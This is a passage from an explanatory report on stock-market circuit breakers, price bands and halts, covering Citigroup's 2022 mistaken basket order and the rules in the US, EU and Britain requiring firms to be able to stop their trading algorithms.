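After the crash of May 2010, American exchanges replaced their first single-stock circuit breakers with price bands, under a scheme called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD). During normal trading hours, a central data service calculates a reference price for each security by averaging its trade prices over the previous five minutes, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). The band extends a set percentage above and below the reference price, and exchanges must prevent trades outside it. For securities above $3, the percentage is 5% for large companies and the more actively traded ETFs, and 10% for most others. Cheaper securities have wider bands.

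A large company's stock with a reference price of $25 has a price band from $23.75 to $26.25. If the best bid rises to $26.25 or the best ask falls to $23.75, the stock enters a limit state. The limit state ends if, within 15 seconds, traders fill the quote at the edge of the band or its owner cancels it. Otherwise, trading in the stock stops on all exchanges for five minutes.

Most limit states end without a pause. In 2025, 97,195 limit states led to 10,763 pauses, or about 43 per trading day. The exchanges made no substantive change to the scheme that year.

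Because the reference price follows the market, a share can rise or fall a long way without a pause if it moves gradually. This allows for genuine changes in value, but it also fails to stop a runaway algorithm that moves the price slowly. In the 50-dollar example, the price rises by half a cent a second, so it stays about 75 cents above its five-minute average. The reference price can lag a little further, because the data service updates it only when it would change by at least 1 percent, but the price still stays less than $1.50 above the reference, and the band begins $2.50 above it. After 45 minutes the share costs $63.50 and trading has never paused. The program would have to push the price up two to three times as fast to trigger a halt.

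### Market-wide thresholds

A separate rule pauses the whole American stock market, along with stock options, when the S&P 500 falls too far below its previous close, but not when it rises. A fall of 7 percent stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. Each 15-minute pause can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m.

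The exchanges arrived at these numbers by trial and error, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). They introduced the first breakers in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index lost 22.6 percent in one day, and set them at falls of 250 and 400 points, then equal to 12 and 19 percent. By October 1997 the thresholds were 350 and 550 points, but the index had risen so much that these were falls of only about 4.5 and 7 percent. On 27 October the market reached the lower threshold at 2:36 p.m. and closed for half an hour. It reached the higher one only 24 minutes after reopening, which ended trading for the day.

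Observers generally agreed afterwards that the thresholds had been too low and too close together, and that the prospect of an early close may have added to the selling. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 10, 20 and 30 percent. Those proved too high in May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9 percent without triggering a halt, and the present thresholds followed in 2012.

The newest change concerns overnight trading. Five exchanges have conditional approval to trade for 23 hours a day, according to Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026), and the overnight session is due to start on 6 December 2026. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets temporary price bands from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. They generally extend 20 percent beyond the day's closing price or the last trade as of 7:45 p.m., whichever gives the wider band. Trading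 does not pause automatically when a price reaches the edge of its band, but the exchange that lists the security may halt it, and any such halt lasts for the rest of the session.

Overnight, stopping a runaway program again depends on a person. If nobody at the firm or the exchange intervened, the program could keep buying for hours at up to 20 percent above the evening's prices. It would not need to be large to move prices that far, because overnight trading accounts for only about 0.9 percent of share volume, though that proportion is growing quickly.

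### Halts on 24 August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, American share prices opened sharply lower after falls at home and abroad. Exchanges paused trading in individual securities 1,278 times that day. An SEC official said that more than 80 percent of the pauses involved ETFs and similar products, according to InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that 327 of these products were paused, which would mean three or four pauses each on average.

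Arbitrageurs normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but to do this they need current prices for the shares and a way to trade them. Both were limited that morning. The New York Stock Exchange opens trading partly by hand, especially on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38 percent of its listed S&P 500 stocks. That figure comes from an SEC staff research note, whose opening pages appear in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The other shares traded on other exchanges in the meantime, but probably at less reliable prices.

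Traders who could not value an ETF had good reason to stop bidding for it. In the opening minutes, the quantity available near the best prices in ETFs and similar products was more than 90 percent below normal. Sell orders therefore pushed many ETFs far below the value of their holdings, until they reached their price bands and trading paused. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* describes the same sequence, from unopened shares to falling ETFs to halts. Each halt removed another price that traders could have used to value or hedge similar funds.

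The bands also slowed the recovery. Nadig (2015) reports in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump* that 60 percent of the pauses came while prices were rising from their lows. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $40 a share, but selling has held its price at about $30 for several minutes. The reference price is now about $30, so a 10 percent band has an upper limit of $33. Returning buyers soon push the price to that limit, and trading can stop for five minutes while the fund is still $7 below the value of its holdings.

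Missing share prices cannot fully explain the mispricing. Nadig points to a large ETF that tracks the Nasdaq 100 and held no shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Nasdaq opens its shares electronically at 9:30, yet this fund was as badly mispriced as one that tracks the S&P 500. A rush of sellers into a thin market would probably have caused trouble even if every share had opened on time.

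The slow opening also prevented a market-wide halt. SPY, the ETF that tracks the S&P 500, was down 7.8 percent by 9:35, and its holdings were down 8 percent at the latest trade prices. But the official index used prices only from each share's home exchange. Until a share opened in New York, the index counted it at Friday's close, so the published index was never down more than 5.2 percent, less than the 7 percent fall that triggers a halt.

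A halt probably would not have helped much. SPY was back above its opening price by 9:40, while a 15-minute halt would have lasted until at least 9:45. But a halt would have given the New York Stock Exchange time to open trading in more of its stocks, and ETF traders would then have had better prices to use.

### China's four days with a circuit breaker

Chinese regulators drafted a market-wide circuit breaker in September 2015 and put it into force at the start of 2016. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day (China Daily, 2016). Rises counted as well as falls, so a surge like Everbright's might have triggered it.

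Monday 4 January was the first trading day under the new rule. Prices fell from the opening, and the first pause came at about 1:13 p.m., according to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016). Soon after trading resumed, the fall reached 7 percent and the market closed. On Thursday 7 January, the market followed the same sequence and closed less than half an hour after opening. DW reported that the index reached the 7 percent threshold one minute after the pause. Because the pause lasted 15 minutes, investors could trade for less than 15 minutes that day.

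The CSRC withdrew the breaker that night. Its spokesman, Deng Ge, said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good (Fortune, *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*, 2016). Analysts told Fortune that the thresholds were too low and too close together. Almost the same thresholds had closed the New York market in October 1997, and Americans had reached the same conclusion then.

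### The magnet effect

If a fall of 7 percent will close the market and prices are already down 5 percent, anyone who needs to sell today has a reason to hurry. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) defines it as the tendency of a limit to attract trading as the price approaches it, because traders fear being unable to exit their positions. Their selling pushes the price towards the threshold and makes a halt more likely.

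Trading halts are most dangerous for investors who have borrowed money. An investor who borrows $75 to hold $100 of shares has a stake of $18 after a 7 percent fall, when the shares are worth $93. If the market stays open, the investor can sell as prices keep falling. If it closes and reopens the next day another 20 percent lower, the shares are worth $74.40, less than the debt. Selling before the halt is therefore safer, even at a poor price.

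*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) examines how such caution affects the whole market by comparing a model market with a breaker to the same market without one. Investors in the model know that a halt will prevent them from adjusting their holdings, so those who have borrowed to buy shares cut back as the threshold approaches. Prices then have to fall far enough for more pessimistic investors to buy the shares. Even if nobody panics, volatility and trading volume jump near the threshold, and the market becomes more likely to reach it. An earlier draft with the same title (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) also found that a breaker tends to lower share prices in general.

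Halts can also help when investors sell because they expect others to sell first, much as depositors may run on a bank that might otherwise have survived. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) studies breakers as a way to contain such runs. A pause can calm these investors, but the threshold that triggers it also gives them a reason to sell before trading stops. Which effect is larger depends on how close the threshold is and how long the market will stay shut.

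China's experience fits the magnet effect, particularly on 7 January, when only one minute passed between the reopening and the close. But two days of trading cannot prove the effect, because bad news could have caused a 7 percent fall anyway, with the pause only interrupting it. Chen and colleagues also tested their predictions on market data and found support for them.

The evidence from shorter pauses is more favourable. Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020) examined about 10,000 European halts from April to December 2016 in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*. Volatility was much lower after the halts, though spreads were wider, according to Shearman's *European Securities and Markets Authority Publishes Evidence*. Volatility would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because halts begin when it is extreme, and extreme volatility rarely lasts.

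### Four halts in March 2020

The market-wide thresholds for halting US trading, set in 2012, were first reached at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when the S&P 500 fell 7 percent on four days within two weeks.

| Date in 2020 | Time of the halt, New York | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
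| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On each day trading resumed after 15 minutes, and the index never fell as far as 13 percent. On 16 March most of its shares had not yet opened on their home exchanges, but the index still triggered the halt within about a second of the opening, so the problem of August 2015 did not recur.

The halts were automatic for shares but not for futures. CME staff stopped trading in stock index futures by hand after hearing of each halt on a conference call, about a minute late, and some 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. CME has since arranged for futures to reopen five minutes before shares do. This gives traders at least one set of current prices to use in valuing shares for the reopening, which many ETF traders lacked in 2015.

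The MWCB Working Group saw no magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent. After each halt the index fell further, then settled at a level with no obvious connection to either threshold. On 11 March it fell 6.07 percent and rebounded before reaching 7 percent. The group therefore rejected a 2016 proposal, prompted by China's experience, to raise the lowest threshold to 10 percent. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, also reported that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect.

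Both bodies were judging their own members' rules. The group's argument is also weaker for the 7 percent threshold than for the 13 percent one. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after heavy overnight falls, which left little time for a magnet effect to develop or be observed. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that the falls seemed to speed up as they approached 7 percent, though it cited the exchange's finding that on three of the four days the market then stayed near that level for hours.

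The different thresholds may explain why these results differ from China's. An American investor facing a 7 percent fall risked being unable to trade for 15 minutes, but the market had to fall another 13 percentage points before it would close. In China, an investor facing a 5 percent fall was two points from being shut out until the next day. Under the present rules, no American fall has come close enough to 20 percent to show whether that threshold has the same effect as China's.

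### What halts miss

Price moves trigger a halt, whatever their cause. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, asked in an interview with MIT Sloan whether it was necessary to pause the market so often in March 2020, during "a major fundamental shock". There was no faulty program that month, and the halts kept everyone from trading on real news. In 2026, the Bank of England raised the idea of a halt that applied only to AI trading. This would let other traders continue, but someone would first have to identify which orders to block.

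Conversely, a faulty program may not move any single price far enough to trigger a halt. Infinium's program moved the price of oil by about 1 percent. Knight's program contributed to moves of more than 5 percent in 75 stocks, but circuit breakers stopped trading in only a handful of them. A market-wide halt was even less likely, because Knight's purchases and sales nearly offset each other.

A halt may not stop a program from sending orders. During the market-wide halt of 18 March 2020, several Cboe exchanges accepted new orders and held them for the reopening. If the faulty program in the 50-dollar example kept sending orders for 200 shares a second to such an exchange, it would have 180,000 shares waiting to trade after 15 minutes. A program with no fault could do the same if it counts only completed trades, like the loop in the first example, because no trades complete during a halt. It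 would avoid this if it counted orders when it sent them or recognised the exchange's halt message. The MWCB Working Group recommended that exchanges require important trading firms to test each year that they can receive and process halt messages.

The American price bands do not apply to options, although a market-wide halt stops options trading too. Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on many separate platforms, and generally no rule requires the others to stop when one pauses trading. A runaway algorithm with accounts on several platforms can therefore continue on the others.

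## Citigroup's mistaken basket order, May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Automatic limits blocked more than half of it. The trader dismissed hundreds of warnings about the rest with one click, and an algorithm began to sell. Fourteen minutes later, the trader found the mistake and cancelled the rest of the order. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and the main indices in Sweden, Finland and Denmark had briefly fallen by 6.5 to 8 percent.

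Like the algorithm that sold E-minis in May 2010, this one had no known fault. The fullest accounts of what happened are the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), in which the two British regulators explained why they had fined the firm. The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms.

### 58 million in the wrong field

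A client had asked Citigroup to sell 24,800 futures on a global share index. The trade would leave the firm exposed to a fall in share prices, so the trader set out to sell European shares as a partial hedge. Because a tool for calculating how much of each share to sell was unavailable, at 08:54 London time the trader entered the sale directly in PTE, the desk's order management system, using a preloaded index of European shares outside Britain.

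PTE accepts the size of a basket either as a dollar value or as a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread across 349 stocks in 13 countries.

The trader checked the size before going on. One field on the screen normally multiplied the number of units by the index's previous closing price. The data feed for that price was down, so PTE used −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which is what someone selling $58 million of shares would expect to see. A blank field would have been safer than this believable but false figure. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not look at them.

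### One click for 646 warnings

At 08:56 PTE opened a window headed "Trade Limit Warning" with 711 messages, only the first 18 of which were visible without scrolling. Of the 711, 65 reported hard blocks and 646 were soft warnings. The window offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose to override without scrolling down.

The hard blocks still rejected every order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The trader then clicked "OK" in a second window, "Final Trade Confirmation", which showed the number of remaining orders and their total value, about $196 billion.

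| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader enters it in PTE | 349 | $444 billion |
| PTE's hard blocks reject | 58 | $248 billion |
| The electronic trading system refuses, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The algorithm receives | 284 | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspend during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancels | 42 | $24.6 billion |
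| Sold by then | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm started at 08:56:40. It was a volume-weighted average price (VWAP) algorithm, which spreads an order over the day according to how much of each share usually trades at each hour. In May 2010 the E-mini algorithm sold faster as current volume rose. Citigroup's algorithm used past volumes, so its own sales could not speed it up in the same way. Firms use such a schedule to get a better price, but here it also slowed the selling. In almost 14 minutes the algorithm sold less than 1 percent of what it had received.

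Four automatic controls also suspended orders while the algorithm was trading. Most of these suspensions probably came from limits on how fast an order could send messages, since the system issued 234 alerts for breaches of those limits. The limits may have held back more of the basket than any size check except the hard blocks, even though they did not measure the basket's size. A suspension was less final than a hard block because monitoring staff had the authority to release the order.

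### Limits that were missing or too loose

PTE in London had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since May 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by 2022. The same block in London would have rejected the whole basket. The FCA found that a rule against orders larger than 95 percent of a share's average daily volume would also have rejected it. Citigroup applied that rule in London, but only to orders that bypassed its algorithms.

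The $2 billion limit applied to each order separately, so it did little to restrict the basket. A basket of 349 orders, each just under the limit, could have been worth nearly $698 billion. Citigroup lowered the limit to $250 million three days after the error. Even the lower limit alone could have let through as much as $73 billion, because 291 orders of up to $250 million each could have passed, the same number that passed the original checks.

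Another control suspended trading in a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the control's threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and did not review it for the next two years. At 15 percent, the control suspended only eight of the orders, worth $2.4 billion. The PRA concluded that the old threshold would have significantly reduced the sales. Some sales would still have gone through, because the control reacts only after the price has moved.

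The London desk got its own $4 billion basket limit on 13 May. The limit is a sensible backstop, but it is 69 times the value the trader meant to sell, and a mistaken basket of $3 billion would still pass. A hard block has to allow the largest genuine trade, so a firm needs other limits, or a person who takes the warnings seriously, to catch mistakes below that level.

### Why nobody reads the warnings

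The order set off a soft warning for baskets above $100 million, but the message was at the bottom of the list of 711 and did not give the basket's value. It read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" (the wave notional is the basket's total value). Missing price data had thus spoiled both the figure the trader checked and the most useful warning. PTE could have treated a missing value as a breach and rejected the basket until someone supplied the price.

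Traders on the desk were used to dismissing this pop-up window. In November 2020, one of them closed it while sending a hedge to the market and later found that a software change had put unwanted price limits on the orders. The trader told the firm that the window often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months earlier, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody checked whether traders' overrides in PTE were appropriate, and warned that mistaken orders could reach and disrupt the market.

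Warning fatigue is the habit of ignoring warnings that appear often and rarely matter. Hospital staff have the same problem with patient monitors and call it alarm fatigue. Research on alarms in hospitals and aircraft has generally found that people respond less often and more slowly when most of the alarms are false.

Dismissing these warning windows unread can be reasonable for the trader. Suppose a trader sees ten a day, or about 2,500 a year, and only one of the 2,500 concerns a serious mistake. If each takes two minutes to read properly, a trader who dismisses them all saves 83 hours a year and is right 2,499 times out of 2,500. For the firm, though, 83 hours of a trader's time is worth far less than the $48 million that Citigroup lost on this order. Removing most of the false warnings would give traders more reason to read the rest, which telling them to be more careful does not do.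 If only 25 windows appeared in a year, one in 25 would matter.

The override button made the problem worse because it applied to every soft warning at once. A trader with a good reason to dismiss one message about a thinly traded share could dismiss a warning about the entire basket with the same click. Making traders scroll to the end first, which the FCA faulted PTE for not doing, would help only a little because people can scroll through 40 screens without reading them.

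A shorter message might not have been enough either. The final confirmation was brief and showed a value of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, and the trader still accepted it. Perhaps traders stop treating a confirmation box as a real question when they nearly always answer "OK".

ESMA prefers that traders retype an order's details before overriding. Retyping the quantity would not have helped here, because the trader would have typed 58 million again. PTE would have found the mismatch if it had asked for the value in dollars and compared the answer with its own total, without relying on the trader to notice it. This check would take a few seconds, an acceptable delay if it applied only to unusually large baskets.

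### Two teams and a chance discovery

2 May was a bank holiday in Britain. The team that normally monitored the algorithms used by Citigroup's own traders was on scheduled leave, and at 08:48 it handed the job to a desk that usually looked after outside clients' orders. The regular team was understaffed even on ordinary days, with one post unfilled for a year.

Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46, the monitoring system showed the covering desk 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The desk could have seen from them that all the orders came from one trader, but it did not pass the alerts on. As prices fell, its staff answered clients' questions about the market, called other trading desks and searched the newswires for a cause. They did not learn that Citigroup was involved until a senior manager told them, after the trader had cancelled the order.

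A second team monitored trading for signs of a disorderly market, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. Filtering is a natural response to warning fatigue, but this filter removed the wrong alerts, hiding most of those about a $163 billion suspension. The second team therefore saw too few alerts, while the first had too many to recognise what mattered. The second team e-mailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

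The trader found the error by chance after opening a risk screen at 09:07 to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The screen should have shown a long position of $1.075 billion, but it showed a short position of $800 million, mostly in European shares and growing quickly. The trader went back to PTE, saw the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30.

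If the $800 million consisted entirely of mistaken sales, the algorithm sold another $600 million after the trader saw the problem and before the cancellation worked. The regulators do not explain why cancelling took several attempts. The cancellation prevented far more selling than had already occurred, since the orders still active were worth $24.6 billion. It worked because the trader knew what the order was supposed to be, could see the actual position on screen, and could stop the whole basket without first finding which part was wrong. Knight's staff, by contrast, had lacked a clear diagnosis for most of 45 minutes.

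### Seven minutes in the Nordic markets

According to the FCA, an index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close within five minutes of the first mistaken sales. The Nordic markets fell furthest. Nasdaq, which runs the exchanges there, measured drops of about 6.5 percent in Denmark, 7 percent in Finland and 8 percent in Sweden, according to Mondo Visione's *Decision By The Nasdaq Stockholm Disciplinary Committee Regarding Citigroup Global Markets Europe* (2024). Prices returned to roughly their earlier levels after about seven minutes. Fortune (2022) reported that Belgium's main index fell by more than 5 percent and France's by 3 percent.

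Both British regulators said only that the error "coincided" with the fall in the indices. They did not need to prove that the error caused the fall, because the firm had broken rules requiring suitable controls, whether or not the lack of those controls moved the market. Nasdaq Stockholm's disciplinary committee, however, saw no reason to doubt that the trader's actions and the firm's weak controls had "initiated and predominantly caused" the event.

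The timing supports the committee, as does the exchange's finding that Citigroup was the main seller. But "predominantly" allows for other contributors. In Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*, John Plassard, a director at the Swiss financial firm Mirabaud, blamed "all the algorithms and stops that were triggered" more than the mistake itself. That would resemble May 2010, when stop-loss orders added to the selling, though nobody has published trading records for the 2022 crash as detailed as those for the E-mini.

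The trader's cancellation probably did not end the crash. Bloomberg places the Swedish fall before 10 a.m. local time (9 a.m. in London). If it lasted seven minutes, prices had recovered before the trader looked at the risk screen at 09:07, while the algorithm was still selling. In May 2010, too, prices rose before the selling stopped. Buyers may have arrived once they saw no news to justify the fall, and the automatic suspensions may have relieved the pressure in some shares. The regulators did not publish the time of each suspension, so it is hard to say how much the suspensions helped.

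A faster response from the monitoring teams would have reduced Citigroup's losses more than the damage to prices. Assuming the average pace of sales before 09:07, cancelling the orders at 09:00 would have limited sales to roughly $260 million, but most of the fall in prices would already have happened. Only a check before the orders left the firm could have prevented the damage to prices entirely.

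Verena Ross, who chairs ESMA, said that the crash highlighted the central role of circuit breakers and that a discussion of their design "might well be warranted", according to Euronews (2022). Under the American rule, a fall of 8 percent would have paused the whole market for 15 minutes, about twice as long as the fall and recovery took.

### Four years of notice

The PRA had criticised Citigroup's controls repeatedly since 2018. In August 2020 it wrote to trading firms that hard and soft blocks on large trades were important. That November it told Citigroup that the firm had too few preventive controls, including checks before trading. Citigroup's review in March 2021 led to a list of 59 improvements, which the firm began working through. The PRA criticised parts of that review in January 2022. When the error occurred three months later, the London desk still lacked the basket limit that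 New York had used for nine years.

One of the earlier incidents involved a true runaway algorithm. In January 2021, Citigroup's technicians switched off a check in its order router because another system already performed it. A software bug switched off three other controls at the same time, including one against duplicate orders. Nobody noticed until May, when the router began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single share. The exchange spotted the problem at 14:27, and Citigroup's IT staff cancelled the parent order by 14:45, after the router had generated 1,066,493 child orders. Citigroup's risk staff received no alert because the bug had disabled the control that should have sent one. Knight had lost the counter in its Power Peg algorithm in much the same way.

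### The fines

The FCA fined the London firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator.

The FCA based its fine on the £480.8 million in revenue that the London desks using PTE had earned since May 2013, when New York introduced its basket limit. It took 15 percent of that revenue, then reduced the result by 45 percent, partly because the firm had repaired its controls and faced a separate fine from the PRA. This ties the penalty to how long London went without a limit that New York already had, which gives other banks a reason to copy good limits across their offices.

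Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, fined a sister company, Citigroup Global Markets Europe, almost €13 million (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The German company had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithms to London but remained responsible for it, according to Markets Media (2024). Nasdaq's Stockholm exchange fined the same company 6 million kronor, complaining among other things that it had not kept its contact details up to date. This is a serious lapse if the exchange needs to reach someone while an algorithm is selling. The Helsinki exchange reprimanded the company and fined it €350,000, according to Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*. In a filing quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2024), Citigroup mentioned inquiries in Britain and Europe but none in the United States.

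The two British fines totalled about $78 million by Zawya's conversion, more than the $48 million trading loss, whereas Knight's fine was a small fraction of its loss. A bank as large as Citigroup can absorb a loss that would ruin a smaller firm, so the loss alone gives it less reason to fix its controls, which strengthens the case for a large fine. The regulators were also right to penalise the companies rather than the trader, who was careless but had to work with a screen that showed a false value and a warning system that the firm's own auditors had criticised.

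## Laws that require trading firms to be able to stop their algorithms

Citigroup's trader could cancel the whole basket from one system, though it took several attempts. Everbright's traders reportedly had to pull out the power cord, and Knight's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a system. Regulators' rules on who must be able to stop an algorithm differ. The rule for American share markets requires brokers to block dangerous orders but doesn't mention a kill switch, which European law explicitly requires. For American futures, the CFTC proposed a requirement similar to Europe's, but withdrew the proposal in 2020 and left the details to the exchanges.

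### American shares: blocking the order

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, six months after the crash of May 2010. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the rule covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or on an alternative trading system, which matches orders without being an exchange. A trading firm that is not a broker usually reaches the exchange through one, so the broker has the duty to stop the firm's orders.

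Paragraph (c)(1) of the rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires brokers to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price, their size, or their duplication of earlier orders. Brokers can apply the price and size check to orders sent over a short period as well as to single orders. Infinium and Knight both sent large numbers of small orders, which a limit on single orders would not have caught.

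A threshold on the total value of orders works much like a kill switch, since it blocks new orders once the total reaches the limit. Suppose the broker in the $50 example sets a threshold of $1 million. The program reaches it after about 100 seconds, when it has bought nearly 20,000 shares and raised the price by 50 cents. If the price then returns to $50, the loss is about $5,000 instead of $3.6 million. But the threshold must be able to reject orders. Knight's $2 million limit could not, and the SEC later fined the firm under this rule.

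The rule does not require brokers to have a way of cancelling orders already resting in the book. It also does not cover what to do with the position that a stopped algorithm leaves behind.

The checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that only the broker may adjust the limits during the day, and that even a sister company trading through the broker may not. A customer in the middle of a losing trade therefore cannot raise its own limit. The checks must also be automatic if any electronic system handles the order before it trades.

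Brokers must review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. The rule does not prescribe any particular test, but the *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists testing as good practice. This includes checking that hard blocks trigger and that the limits would stop a large order in a thinly traded share.

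Some of the faults FINRA found at brokers resemble those in the earlier cases. Some brokers had no adequate procedure for resetting a limit after temporarily raising it, which is how Citigroup's price control stayed at 15 percent for two years. Others left certain types of order out of their price checks, or ran several control systems without adding up a customer's messages across them.

FINRA also describes a useful check that compares the price of each child order with the market price when the first one was sent. In the 50-dollar example, a 2 percent limit measured from that starting price stops the program at 51 dollars, after 200 seconds, while a 2 percent limit measured from the current price never stops it.

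### European firms: cancelling everything at once

The main European rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6. They supplement MiFID II, the EU's principal law on financial markets, and Britain kept them after leaving the EU. Article 12 requires a trading firm to be able to cancel "any or all of its unexecuted orders" immediately in an emergency, on every venue it is connected to. Better Regulation's copy of the EU text, *Article 12 Kill functionality*, lists no known changes since the article took effect in January 2018.

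Article 12 calls this ability "kill functionality", but requires only that firms be able to cancel orders. The program in the 50-dollar example uses market orders, which leave nothing to cancel, so a firm that met only Article 12 would still be buying a second later. Other articles require firms to be able to switch off the algorithm itself in stressed markets (Article 5) and to have arrangements for shutting it down (Article 14).

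In 2017 someone asked ESMA whether a firm had to link all its systems so that a single button could cancel every order. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) answers that the firm must be able to cancel any or all outstanding orders immediately. Article 12 does not mention a button. CQG's *Emergency Controls* describes a page that one software supplier built to meet the requirement. Users can filter the orders they want to cancel by trader, account, contract, algorithm and other criteria, and must then confirm the request. The filters let a firm stop one algorithm and leave the rest running, but a user in a hurry could make the wrong selection.

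A firm can filter orders only if it knows where each one came from, so Article 12 also requires it to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible. Knight's staff could not do this for the positions in the 33 Account. Compliance staff must at all times have access to the kill switch or be able to reach someone who does (Article 2). A broker that gives clients direct access to an exchange must be able to stop their orders too (Article 21).

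Under Article 16, the monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. In five seconds, the program in the 50-dollar example buys 1,000 shares, on which the firm stands to lose $12.50. But Everbright's and Infinium's programs each sent all their unwanted orders within about three seconds, so an alert could have met the deadline and still come too late to stop any of them. People must act "as soon as possible", with no fixed time limit. Citigroup's covering desk did not pass on any of the 284 alerts it received.

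The automatic limits in Article 15 can take effect without human intervention. Firms must count every order towards their limits as soon as they send it, so a runaway program's orders still count if confirmations are lost. They must also limit repeated executions, much as FIA recommends. For derivatives, Article 17 requires position limits in units that suit the product. This requirement might have led Infinium to notice that its crude oil strategy had a limit meant for an ETF.

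Firms must test once a year that these controls, including the kill functionality, can withstand twice the highest message volume of the previous six months (Article 10). This should expose weaknesses like that of Knight's risk screen, which fell behind when trading was heavy. Doubling the recent peak may not be enough, because Everbright's program sent about 147 times as many orders as were in the trader's first basket that morning. Firms must also keep the tests separate from the live system, so a firm can pass them without ever having cancelled a real order on an exchange.

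Article 14 covers open positions only in outline. A firm's emergency plan must set out when to use the kill functionality and how to manage outstanding orders and positions by other means. The firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and it must review and test the plan every year. Article 14 does not require the firm to sell an open position, which is sensible because an immediate sale could push prices down as much as the faulty algorithm had pushed them up.

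Trading venues have a matching duty under Article 18 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), in the version that the FCA publishes for Britain. They must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the member asks because it cannot technically delete them itself, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or when the venue or a regulator has suspended trading. The E-mini algorithm's orders in May 2010 were neither duplicates nor mistakes, so it would have met none of these conditions until someone suspended it.

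### American futures: a detailed rule and its replacement

SEC staff confirm that Rule 15c3-5 does not cover ordinary futures, so it would not have applied to Infinium's oil trades or to the E-mini order. In November 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation AT to cover algorithmic trading in futures. It would have required many trading firms to register, limit their messages and order sizes, and have a system that could disengage an algorithm, cancel its resting orders and block new ones. The shutdown requirement went further than Article 12, which covers only cancellation.

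The industry objected to the proposal's cost and detail, and above all to a provision that would have let the authorities inspect a firm's source code, a valuable trade secret, without a subpoena. A revised version in 2016 did not settle the dispute, and the CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020. That December it adopted three Electronic Trading Risk Principles, which require futures exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, to apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and to tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions.

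An older CFTC rule requires the firms that clear customers' trades to set limits and screen electronic orders against them. Neither that rule nor the principles require a trading firm to have a kill switch.

| | American shares | EU and British firms | American futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 | Electronic Trading Risk Principles |
| Who must be able to stop orders | The broker | The trading firm, and any broker giving it direct access | The exchange |
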